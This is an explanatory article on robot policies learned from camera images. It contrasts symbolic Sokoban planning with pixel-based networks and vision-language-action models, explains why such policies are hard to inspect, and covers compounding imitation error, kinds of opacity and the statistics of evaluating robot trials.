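# Robot and planning policies learned from camera images: why they are opaque, and how they might be explained, verified and supervised

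## Acting from images instead of symbols

An image-based policy is a neural network that takes camera images as input and outputs a robot's next movement. Engineers train the network on many examples instead of programming in what a box is or what happens when a robot pushes one. After training, the network's internal numbers are arranged so that it produces similar movements in similar scenes. Robots now use such policies to make espresso, fold laundry and drive wheel loaders.

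Counting how often these policies succeed is easy, but explaining why one produced a particular movement is much harder, because the explanation lies in millions or billions of numbers that carry no labels. People therefore disagree about what would justify relying on such a policy while a person stays responsible for what it does. Some would accept a good record of measured performance. Others want the policy to make decisions through symbols that people can read, or they want an explanation of the trained network, a mathematical proof of safety, or a monitor that calls in a human when things go wrong.

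A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observation to its next action. The observation is the data from the agent's sensors, such as a camera image. The state is the true condition of the world, which may include things the camera images don't show, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

Engineers train policies in two broad ways. In imitation learning, they record an expert, human or machine, and adjust the network until its actions match the expert's. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the network to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions without an expert to copy, a scoring rule returns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Many systems combine the two.

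In an older way of deciding what a robot should do, an engineer describes the situation without images, as a list of named facts that are each true or false. This list is called a symbolic state. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

### One position, written two ways

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until they are on marked cells. The agent cannot pull boxes. A small room might have nine floor cells surrounded by walls, with the agent in cell 7 and one box in cell 5 that has to reach cell 3.

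```
cells    1 2 3        facts    RobotAt(7), BoxAt(5)
         4 5 6        goal     BoxAt(3)
         7 8 9
```

The agent can solve the puzzle in five moves: up to 4, right (which pushes the box to 6), down to 8, right to 9, and up (which pushes the box into 3). Another five-move solution starts by going right. If the agent pushes the box down to cell 8, the puzzle becomes unsolvable, because the box is then against the bottom wall and the agent can't get beneath it to push it back up.

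A planner needs to know what the actions do as well as how things stand. Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, print a bare move action whose only precondition is that the robot is at the starting location. With the remaining rules of the game filled in, two actions are enough:

```
Move(a, b)      if     RobotAt(a), b is next to a, b is empty
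                then   RobotAt(a) becomes false, RobotAt(b) becomes true

Push(a, b, c)   if     RobotAt(a), BoxAt(b), c is empty,
                       a, b and c lie next to each other in a line
                then   the robot is at b and the box is at c
```

The planner tries every action whose preconditions hold, works out the resulting facts, and repeats the process from there until those facts include the goal. The room has eighteen facts that can change (nine possible places for the robot, nine for the box), so there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways of marking them true or false. Only 72 of those are real positions, with one robot and one box in different cells, and a computer can search them instantly. Larger problems can take much longer. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, and no known algorithm is fast on every case. Because planning can be so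 slow, researchers wanted to reuse what a planner had already worked out on similar problems.

A program can use a symbolic description of the world to simulate actions, check that a move is legal before making it, and prove that a position has no solution. But the description leaves out everything its author did not name, such as a wet floor or a box too heavy to shift. It also leaves out how anyone obtained the facts. If the box has slipped to cell 6 and the list still has it at 5, the planner will reason correctly from the wrong starting position.

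The same position can also be shown as an image. In the rendering that Groshev and colleagues used, the agent is a red dot, the boxes are purple dots, the walls are blue squares and the goal is a green square. Nobody has to write out an image's contents by hand, and a photograph of a real room would include a wet floor even if nobody had thought of it. But the image does not mark a box's purple pixels as one object, link them to the purple pixels in the next image, or specify what a push changes, so a symbolic planner has nothing to search. A network that acts from the image has to encode all of this in its weights in some form.

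### A network that copies a planner

Groshev and colleagues set out to train exactly such a network. They call what it learns a generalised reactive policy: one policy that picks actions for many problems of the same kind, including problems absent from its training. In their notation, for a domain K such as Sokoban,

$$GRP_K:\ \bigcup_{\Pi} \mathcal{O}_{K,\Pi}\ \to\ \bigcup_{\Pi} \mathcal{A}[\mathcal{E}_{\Pi}]$$

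Here Π is a single problem (one room with its walls, boxes and goals), 𝒪 is the set of possible observations of that problem, and 𝒜[ℰ] is the set of actions that its objects allow. A side condition requires that an observation of one room lead to an action belonging to that same room. "Reactive" means that the policy chooses a move from the current picture without searching.

The training data came from a symbolic planner. The team generated 9,000 random Sokoban wall layouts, chose five start and goal arrangements for each, and solved them with an off-the-shelf planner, Fast-Forward. They recorded each of the 45,000 solutions as a series of pictures with the planner's moves attached. The planner used written rules of Sokoban, which the network never received. The team argues that recordings of people solving problems could serve as well, in which case nobody would need to write the rules.

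A policy for many problems has to take the goal into account, so the network receives two pictures, one of the current position and one of the goal. This means a single plan can supply many training examples, because any stretch of a shortest plan is itself a shortest route between its two ends. The five-move solution above passes through six positions, which make fifteen pairs of an earlier and a later position. Each pair is a small Sokoban problem with a known answer. The number of pairs is roughly half the square of the plan's length, but the team drew only as many as the plan had steps, which about doubled the data.

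The network is a stack of convolutions, small filters that slide over the picture and apply the same weights everywhere. The best version had fourteen layers and fed the original pictures in again at each one. It predicted the next move and the number of moves still to go. In a comparison on a smaller training set, a network that predicted plan length and used the extra pairs solved 84.4% of problems, against 81.4% for one that did neither. To handle rooms of any size, the last stage keeps only a window of values around the agent's cell. The network therefore has to be given the agent's position, a small piece of symbolic knowledge in a design that otherwise uses only pixels.

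On 9×9 rooms that were not in the training set, the policy solved 97% of problems with one box and 87% of those with two. These results, from 2017 and on small, clean drawings, are now of historical interest. The paper's comparison of network depths is more relevant today. An eight-layer network chose a different move from the planner 6.8% of the time and solved 83% of problems, while a single-layer network with the same number of weights differed 12.9% of the time and solved 38%. Small errors accumulate over a long plan, so a policy can choose individual moves nearly as well as another and still do far worse over a whole task.

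Sometimes the agent failed by stepping back and forth between two boxes forever, because the policy always chose the same action for the same image. Adding some randomness to its choices fixed most of these loops but introduced the risk of an occasional random push into a dead end. The policy also often chose wrongly when it had to decide which box to move first more than twenty steps before the choice mattered. Success fell as plans got longer. Yet some rooms that took a planner a long time were easy for the network, because large open spaces multiply the moves a search has to consider, while the agent can cross them with a simple routine.

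The predicted number of remaining moves can also guide A*, a standard search method that explores positions in order of the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps left. With the network's prediction as the estimate, A* explored about a tenth as many positions as with a conventional estimate based on grid distance, including in rooms larger than any in training. The plans were close to the shortest possible. The symbolic rules again determine which moves are allowed, so any plan the search returns is legal. A bad prediction makes the search slower or the plan a few steps longer. Groshev and colleagues recommend this combination where users want stronger guarantees or an explanation in the classical sense.

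### What "generalise" can mean

People use one word for several abilities, and a symbolic description supplies some of them without any learning at all.

| What is new | With a symbolic description | From pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: the walls and boxes stand elsewhere | Free. The planner takes the new facts and searches again. | Training must cover it. The 97% and 87% measure this. |
| Size: a bigger room, more boxes | The rules carry over unchanged, but the search may take far longer. | The network must accept bigger pictures, and longer plans fail more often. |
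| Appearance: a green box, dimmer light | Free, so long as the facts are still correct. BoxAt(5) has no colour. | Every pixel of the box changes. Training must cover it. |
| Objects: something not met before | Free for another box. For a box that rolls, someone must write a new action. | Depends on what the new thing has in common with the training data. |
| Instructions: a different goal | Free for any goal the named facts can express, impossible otherwise. | Needs a goal picture or a sentence, and a network that has learned to use it. |

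The entries marked "free" depend on having correct facts. Repainting the box does not change BoxAt(5), but it may well make the program that decides from the camera image whether BoxAt(5) is true fail. Much of the difficulty has moved into perception. Networks can learn that job too, and advocates of readable symbols propose using them for it.

Developers of robot models now score these abilities separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives that model a progress score of 0.83 on situations like those in training, 0.81 when the visual scene changes, 0.76 for new instructions, 0.70 for new tasks and 0.54 when the movements have to be new. A single score for "generalisation" would have hidden these differences. The 2017 Sokoban policy was good at new layouts but was not tested on a repainted box.

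### From a steered van to vision-language-action models

Controlling a machine directly from camera images is an old idea. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from pictures of the road. Groshev and colleagues cite that paper for behavioural cloning. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described agents that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, using reinforcement learning. Around the same time Sergey Levine and colleagues at Berkeley trained networks, which they called visuomotor policies, to turn a robot's camera image into motor torques for jobs such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. These are early examples of end-to-end policies on a robot arm, in which one system is trained from sensor input to action with no hand-designed stages between.

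Each of those networks was trained for a narrow job, and none could take an instruction in words. Even the Atari agents, which shared a design, needed a separate training run for every game. That changed in July 2023 with Google's RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how the team trained a model that already handled images and text to write robot commands. The input was a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The output was a string of numbers like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", most of which set the gripper's position, angle and opening. After the arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture and the cycle repeated.

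To collect the robot data for RT-2, people steered thirteen robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over seventeen months. Taylor Swift did not appear in that data, but the robot still moved the can to her photograph because the model had also been trained on internet data that included her name and face. Google named this kind of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It is a large network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Both the approach and the name caught on.

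### How a current VLA produces a movement

Writing actions as text is slow and coarse for fine work at high speed. *π0* (2024), from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, introduced a design that many later models follow. It keeps a vision-language model as the backbone and adds a separate set of weights, called the action expert, that produces the motor commands. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) also separates understanding from action, with a tower for each.

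The most detailed recent account comes from Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, also from Physical Intelligence. Their model works in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras (one at the front, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the rear) deliver images of 448 by 448 pixels, along with up to six frames of recent history from each. A vision encoder, a network of 400 million parameters, converts the pictures into lists of numbers, or tokens.
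2. The instruction enters as text tokens and the positions of the robot's joints as further tokens. The backbone, with about four billion parameters, processes all of it together.
3. The action expert, with 860 million parameters, draws on the backbone's internal values and generates a chunk of fifty future actions in one go.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of those, which at fifty actions a second takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. By then the next chunk is on its way from newer images.

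The text that enters at the second step can include more than the task. It may name the next subtask ("open the fridge door"), which comes from a second network or from a person coaching the robot. It may also include a quality rating from one to five and a label saying whether the robot made a mistake. Ai and colleagues trained on both failures and successes, each with its label, and at run time they always ask for quality five and no mistakes. Another network, with fourteen billion parameters, can add an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. People can read some of this input, but unlike with a symbolic state, no written rule connects "open the fridge door" to what the arm then does.

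The action expert generates its chunk by flow matching, a method that *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes as widely used in modern robot foundation models. Flow matching trains the network to turn random noise into one of the demonstrated movements, which avoids averaging them. In the Sokoban room, for example, the two shortest solutions start with different moves, up or right. If a robot that moves continuously learned from equal numbers of both, and was trained to make its output as close as possible to all the demonstrations at once, it would move diagonally, straight into the box.

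Let *A* be a chunk of actions from a demonstration, *o* the observation and instruction that went with it, and ε a chunk of random noise of the same shape. Mix the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. In between it travels along a straight line, and its velocity on that line is always *A* − ε. The network, written v with weights θ, receives the mixture, the observation and τ, and training adjusts it to predict that velocity:

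$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The 𝔼 stands for an average over demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ. When the robot acts there is no *A* to aim at. The action expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted velocity in N small steps:

$$A^{\tau + 1/N} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{N}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

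If the demonstrated value of a command was 0.8 and its noise was −0.4, the velocity is 1.2, and five steps of 0.24 lead from the noise to the action. In practice, many demonstrated movements are still possible near the noise end, and the network predicts a blend of their velocities. As τ rises, the path bends towards one of these movements. Where it ends depends on the starting noise, so the same images and instruction can produce different movements on different runs.

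π0.7 takes five such steps per chunk. *RoboQuest* (2026), a set of tests in which simulated robots search and inspect, gives a good sense of the proportions for an older model, π0.5. Three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels go in, which comes to some 450,000 numbers, together with the robot's own joint readings and the instruction. Ten steps later 240 numbers come out: twenty actions, one second's worth, each with twelve values for the arm, gripper, wheels and torso. The Sokoban planner had eighteen facts, every one of them with a name.

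Designs differ in how the image and the instruction reach the action expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares π0.5 with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the expert shares attention layers with the backbone, which let one part of a network draw on values in another. GR00T uses separate attention layers to connect the two, and takes in the words of the instruction only at every fourth layer. In both models, the expert receives the scene and the instruction only through these connections. Neither model has a component designed to match words to objects, so any such matching has to arise inside the backbone during training.

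"End-to-end" is also only partly accurate for some of these systems. In π0.7, as in its predecessor *π*0.6* (2025), the corrections that train the action expert do not reach the backbone. The backbone learns from actions written as tokens, which makes training steadier. Other groups have removed a stage. 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia that has no separate vision encoder. Pixels pass through a thin layer straight into a two-billion-parameter backbone, because the team reasons that encoders discard the edges, depth and local geometry that a gripper needs. The team also found that training on robot data alone severely damaged the model's language ability and gave 10.7% success in randomised simulated scenes. Mixing ordinary image-and-text data back in raised that to 69.4%,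 so much of what looks like robotic skill in new surroundings depends on general knowledge of pictures and words.

### The leading models at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable VLA. Its predecessor had added whole-body control, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, July 2026). A companion model handles video understanding, the use of software tools and cooperation between robots, according to Hansen and Xu (2026) in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The other models that come up most in research are NVIDIA's GR00T line and Physical Intelligence's π models, partly because outsiders can run some of them and study their internals. A newer group of models, including Runway's open-weight "world action model"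 *Praxis-1*, starts from networks that generate video.

Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) gives the example of a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial site with nobody in the cab. The company's method is the same across industries. Developers record demonstrations, train the model on them and try it out on the robot. If it fails at something, they record more demonstrations of that, without having to find out why the policy failed.

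## Why a policy learned from pixels is hard to inspect

Developers who want to know why a policy failed can copy its weights, replay the camera images and recompute the movement. But this gives them a very long list of multiplications and additions, and they still have to find the reason for the movement somewhere in it.

### One wrong move, traced twice

In another example from the same nine-cell Sokoban room, the box is in cell 5, the goal is in cell 3, and the agent starts in cell 2. The agent moves down, pushing the box into cell 8, against the bottom wall, which makes the puzzle unsolvable.

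Suppose a symbolic planner chose this move. Its records show the following:

```
facts    RobotAt(2), BoxAt(6)
plan     Move(2, 5), Move(5, 8), Move(8, 9), Push(9, 6, 3)
```

The first action requires cell 5 to be empty. The list puts the box in cell 6, but anyone who looks into the room can see that it is in cell 5. The plan would have worked if the list had been right, so the repair should be made in the program that supplied the false fact.

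If the list correctly has BoxAt(5), the inspector checks the rules next. Move may lack the precondition that the new cell must be empty. The planner then allows the agent to walk through boxes, and it may well return a plan that begins with Move(2, 5), because some of those plans take six steps, the same as the best legal plan. Adding the precondition fixes this move and all others like it.

A network like those Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games could instead control the agent in the room. Its input is the last four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 values. With the layer sizes of the 2015 Atari design, the network turns these into 12,800 values, then 5,184, 3,136 and 512, and finally into one score for each of the four directions. The agent moves down because "down" has the highest score. Calculating the scores takes about 1.7 million weights.

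An inspector can work backwards from that score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 values before it, and easily find the largest contribution. It might come from value 317, which depends on 3,136 other values, none of which is labelled. The network has no entry for "cell 5 is empty" that somebody could compare with the room. It may have encoded the box's position wrongly, which would resemble the planner's false fact. It may have encoded the position correctly but nothing about boxes getting stuck against walls. Or the picture may resemble many training pictures in which down was the right move. Each fault needs a different repair, and the inspector can't tell from the sums which one occurred.

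The inspector can experiment, for example by shifting the box in the picture and recording how the scores change, but must first guess which features of the image affect them. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, see little reason to expect that the abstractions a system learns will match the ones people use.

### No rule for the pixels

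With symbols, the safety rule "never push the box into cell 7, 8 or 9" fits on one line, and a program can check every planned push against it. To write the same rule for pixels, an engineer would have to identify every set of frames in which the box is about to end up against the bottom wall. At 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Nearly all of these inputs are meaningless noise, and nobody has a formula that separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Because engineers can't write the rule, they train the network with examples instead, and so they have no written rule to check it against.

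The people who demonstrate a skill often can't state the rule behind it either. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recalls the classic classroom example of tying shoelaces, which people find much easier to show than to describe. A robot can now learn such a skill from demonstrations alone, and then neither the teacher nor the network has a written account of it.

### Reasons that lie several moves ahead

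An image classifier's mistake is visible in a single output, such as the label "dog" on a photograph of a cat, but a policy's action often makes sense only because of a later one. In the five-move solution from the previous section, the agent first pushes the box from cell 5 to cell 6 so that it can later stand in cell 9 and push the box up to the goal. The planner's output contains this connection, because BoxAt(6) is a result of the first push and a precondition of the second. Planning researchers call this a causal link and have long used such links to justify individual actions. A network trained to copy the planner only has to output "right" for a certain picture, which it can do without representing the second push.

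Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods built for single decisions therefore fall short here. Feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input that influenced an output, may show that the box's pixels mattered, but not how the action serves the long-term goal. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) reach a similar conclusion about such methods in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

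A sequence of decisions also involves more things to explain. Baier and colleagues list the decisions, the algorithm that produced them, and the environment, including any mismatch between the agent's model of the world and the real one. If a wheel loader drops gravel beside a truck, the cause could be a poor approach ten seconds earlier, the training method, or a wrong estimate of where the truck was. Even a readable plan is hard to communicate when it has hundreds of steps. The mistake may also come long before the failure. Someone who examined only the last few pictures would have missed that the Sokoban policy of Groshev and colleagues had started with the wrong box.

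### Small errors over a long task

Unlike a classifier's output, a robot's movement changes the next image the policy receives. After a slightly wrong movement, that image is slightly unlike those in the policy's training data, which makes another wrong movement more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. The expert's policy is π\*, and the learned policy π picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

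$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see where the square comes from, suppose the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in situations like those in its training, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε. After that, training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step adds 1 to the total cost. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore add T, one at step 2 can add T − 1, and so on. The expected total cost is at most εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

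The table shows the expected extra cost at a mistake rate of 1%, for a policy that recovers immediately from every mistake and for one that never recovers from its first.

| Steps | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.23 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the length of a short task doubles the cost in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second. At 100 steps the bound equals the highest cost a run can have, so it no longer guarantees anything. The bound is useful only if the mistake rate is below one in T, where T is the number of steps. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a robotics contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, reports that household tasks can take thousands of steps. The contest's training data also contained only successful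 runs, with no examples of recovering from a mistake.

How much a policy's mistakes add to the cost of a task depends heavily on whether they can be corrected. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε if the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of u, where ε is the policy's mistake rate in the situations it gets itself into. In Sokoban, a step the wrong way usually adds two moves, while pushing a box against the wrong wall loses the game. In DAgger, the paper's training method, the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy is trained again with these answers added to the data. Without such data, a policy may fail in a situation that no demonstration contains, and an inspector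 has no expert action to compare with the policy's.

The 2010 bound counts any departure from the expert's action as a full mistake. This suits Sokoban, which has four moves, but a motor command of 0.81 would count as wrong if the expert's was 0.80, so ε would be close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead. It shows that even in some physically stable systems, where disturbances die out if left alone, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is worse than the quadratic growth in the 2010 bound. Policies can avoid this if they commit to several actions at a time, choose among quite different movements, or are trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations.

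Most current robot policies commit to several actions at a time. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove that in the worst case the error of a one-step policy can grow like 2<sup>H</sup> over H steps. For a policy that acts in chunks of k steps, the limit is (k + 1)<sup>H/k</sup>. Over twenty steps, the error can grow by a factor of about a million for single steps, compared with 121 for chunks of ten. On Libero-90, a set of ninety simulated manipulation tasks, image-based policies succeeded 68.9% of the time with single steps and 89.2% with chunks. A policy that chose one action at a time but always from an older image succeeded 94.0% of the time. The team attributes this to older images containing less of the policy's own accumulated error. This complicates inspection, because the image that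 led to a movement may be up to half a second older than the one on the screen when the movement happens.

Some failures that look like accumulated error occur because the demonstrator relied on memory that the policy lacks. A person teaching a robot to open a drawer may pause to check the grip and then pull. A policy that receives only the last two frames can't tell how long the pause has lasted. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) saw simulated arms repeatedly line up with a table leg without ever picking it up. In their furniture task, accumulated error mattered a lot with 100 demonstrations, but with 200 or more, the demonstrator's unrecorded memory had the larger effect on how many steps a policy should commit to. Lazzati and colleagues give memory less weight, since it predicted little of the gain from chunking across their tasks. Where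 missing memory is the cause, even a complete understanding of the network would not reveal why the demonstrator moved on, because the policy never received that information.

### Kinds of opacity

In a 2016 paper, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity that comes from secrecy, from a lack of technical training, and from the way machine learning works at scale. A robot policy can be opaque in all three ways at once. If its developer keeps the weights and training data private, outside researchers can't examine them without a court order or an open release. A site manager who has the files but can't read code needs a course or an adviser. Neither access nor training helps the engineers who built the network and still can't tell what a particular value inside it represents.

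Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, concentrates on what remains hidden from skilled people with full access, and divides it further:

- **Functional transparency** means knowing which algorithm a system carries out. For a robot policy, engineers know the learning algorithm, such as behavioural cloning, but not the rule from pictures to movements that it produced.
- **Structural transparency** means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Engineers have the layers, the connections and the weights, and can follow any single calculation. They don't know how much each part contributes to the behaviour.
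- **Run transparency** means knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. For a robot, that includes the camera frames, the joint readings, the random noise the action expert started from and the moment each chunk arrived.

Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. A team with good logs can replay a collision exactly and still be unable to state the rule that led to it. A team using a symbolic planner can know all its rules, but if nobody saved the facts it used in a run, the team can't tell which one was false. Run transparency is the easiest to provide for a learned policy, since it mostly takes storage and disciplined logging.

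### Who needs to know what

Imagine that a wheel loader with nobody in the cab swings its bucket towards a parked pickup truck and stops just short of it.

The designer wants to prevent a repeat and has days to investigate. Vouros writes that developers need explanations of an algorithm's inner workings. Here, the designer needs to know whether the fault lies in how the network encodes the pickup, in the demonstrations or in the action expert, because more training data would fix only some of these faults.

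The operator, who watches several machines from a cabin, has only seconds to decide what to do. According to Vouros, operators have to judge when to trust an agent, when to take control, and when to give it further advice. For that they need a working idea of how the machine tends to behave, in the terms of their own trade. An operator who knows that the loader misjudges distances in low sun can act on it. A list of the most active values in the network might help the designer, but the operator couldn't use it.

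The pickup's driver, walking back across the site, has no screen and no training. The driver needs to know where the bucket will go next and whether the machine has detected a person. A warning light or a predictable movement may convey this better than text. Afterwards, the driver may ask why it happened and who is responsible. Baier and colleagues note that people readily attribute human traits to systems that act over time. An explanation such as "It was trying to reach the dump truck" will therefore sound convincing whether or not it is true.

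A certifier decides whether machines of this type may work near people, so even a perfect account of one swing of the loader is not enough. The certifier has to know under which conditions the loader is safe, how often it fails, and whether those answers will still hold after the next software update. Some people think certifiers can answer these questions from a good enough record of trials, without anyone looking inside the network.

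## The view that measured performance is enough

People who would trust a policy on its record judge it much as doctors judge a drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without a settled explanation of why it works. Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because their theory of how cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would keep it from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong and that smaller operations worked as well.

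The philosopher Alex London applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), London asks why anyone should hold machines to a standard of explanation that people don't meet. He argues that where nobody understands the underlying causes well, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one means more missed diagnoses. Buijsman also describes a related position, computational reliabilism, which holds that people may believe the results of a process that is right most of the time, even if they can't follow it. Its supporters want more than a good test score, however. They would reject a program that rated criminality from photographs of faces, even if it did well on a test, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality.

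Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people who ask for an explanation usually want something else, such as a justification for relying on the system or an assurance that it doesn't discriminate, and that there may be a more direct way to get it. An account of what happened inside the network may not help them. In Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021), Krishnan compares such an account to asking people why they gave an answer and hearing about their neurons. On this view, a certifier who wants to know how often a wheel loader's bucket hits something should count the collisions.

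Engineers who build end-to-end systems also argue that this design can improve performance. In a modular self-driving car, one program finds the other road users, another predicts where they will go, and another plans the car's path. Each program passes on only what its designer chose to include. If the detection program describes a pedestrian as a box with a position and a speed, the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. In 2016, NVIDIA engineers who had trained a network to steer a car from camera images argued that such systems would eventually perform better because training adjusts all their parts for driving, rather than for intermediate targets that people picked, such as finding lane markings. Tesla later told its customers that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities. The NEO-VLA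 team gave a similar reason for removing the vision encoder from its robot model.

Whether a single network drives better also has to be measured. Buijsman's main objection is that even a correct measurement of the AI may not predict the outcome, because a person often decides what to do with the AI's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and some got advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. Those with advice scored 53.9%, against 55.5% for those without, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. This objection matters for a robot that asks an operator for approval, but much less for one that sends fifty commands a second. People who think measured performance is enough can also reply that the trials should have measured the person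 and the machine together.

Buijsman also argues that organisations use explanations to work out what to change after a mistake. Physical Intelligence's developers do this without explanations. They collect more data on whatever failed and retrain. But retraining produces a different policy, which strictly speaking has no performance record yet.

### What a run of trials can prove

Suppose a robot clears a table in 45 of 50 trials. It succeeded 90% of the time, but its true success rate, the share it would reach over endless trials in the same conditions, may be higher or lower. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is

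$$P(k) = \binom{50}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{50-k}$$

A policy would succeed in 45 or more of 50 trials only 2.5% of the time if its true success rate were 78.2%, and in 45 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if its true rate were 96.7%. The rates in between form the 95% confidence interval, about 78% to 97%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments. A second policy that cleared the table in 40 of 50 trials would have an interval of about 66% to 90%, and a standard significance test would not establish that the first policy is better.

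For safety, the more interesting case is a policy that has not failed yet. If it fails with probability f on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials, f is 0.99%, so 300 trials without a failure show that the policy fails at most about once in a hundred trials. That is a lot of laboratory work for a modest result. At that failure rate, a loader moving 500 buckets a day would fail about five times daily.

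The calculation also depends on the trials resembling the conditions in which the policy will be used. Three hundred successes at noon don't bound the failure rate in low sun, and scores are often quite different when researchers deliberately change the lighting or the camera angle.

### Comparing policies on real robots

Most laboratory trials only test whether a new policy beats an old one, and even that comparison can easily go wrong. An operator who hopes the new policy will win may set out the objects a little more carefully for it, or the gripper may wear down between one policy's trials and the other's.

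*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares kinds of starting noise for flow matching, reports a careful evaluation on a pair of robot arms. The researchers set out the objects in a fixed arrangement and ran every candidate from it in random order before moving to the next arrangement. The operator did not know which candidate was running. Changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention therefore affected all candidates about equally. A person scored each run as a success or failure and recorded which milestones the robot reached, such as picking up a rotor, seating it and tightening its lock ring.

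The number of trials needed depends on the difference between the policies' success rates, which nobody knows beforehand. Under common statistical settings, it takes roughly 300 trials of each policy to distinguish a 55% success rate from 45%, while a dozen or so may be enough to distinguish 82% from 35%. Checking the results at ten evenly spaced points with an ordinary 5% test, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%.

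Sequential tests make it safe to stop a series of trials early. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for robot policies that needs close to the smallest possible number of trials. The test starts by assuming that the new policy's success rate is no higher than the old one's (the null hypothesis) and stops when the evidence against this is strong enough.

A simpler test of the same general kind works like a bet. The tester starts with one point, runs both policies from each arrangement, and ignores the pairs in which both succeed or both fail. After each remaining pair, the tester multiplies the points by 1.5 if the new policy won and by 0.5 if it lost. If the new policy is no better, it wins at most half of these pairs on average, so the points don't tend to grow, and the chance that they ever reach 20 is at most one in twenty. The tester can check after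 every pair and stop once the points reach 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, or ten wins with one loss.

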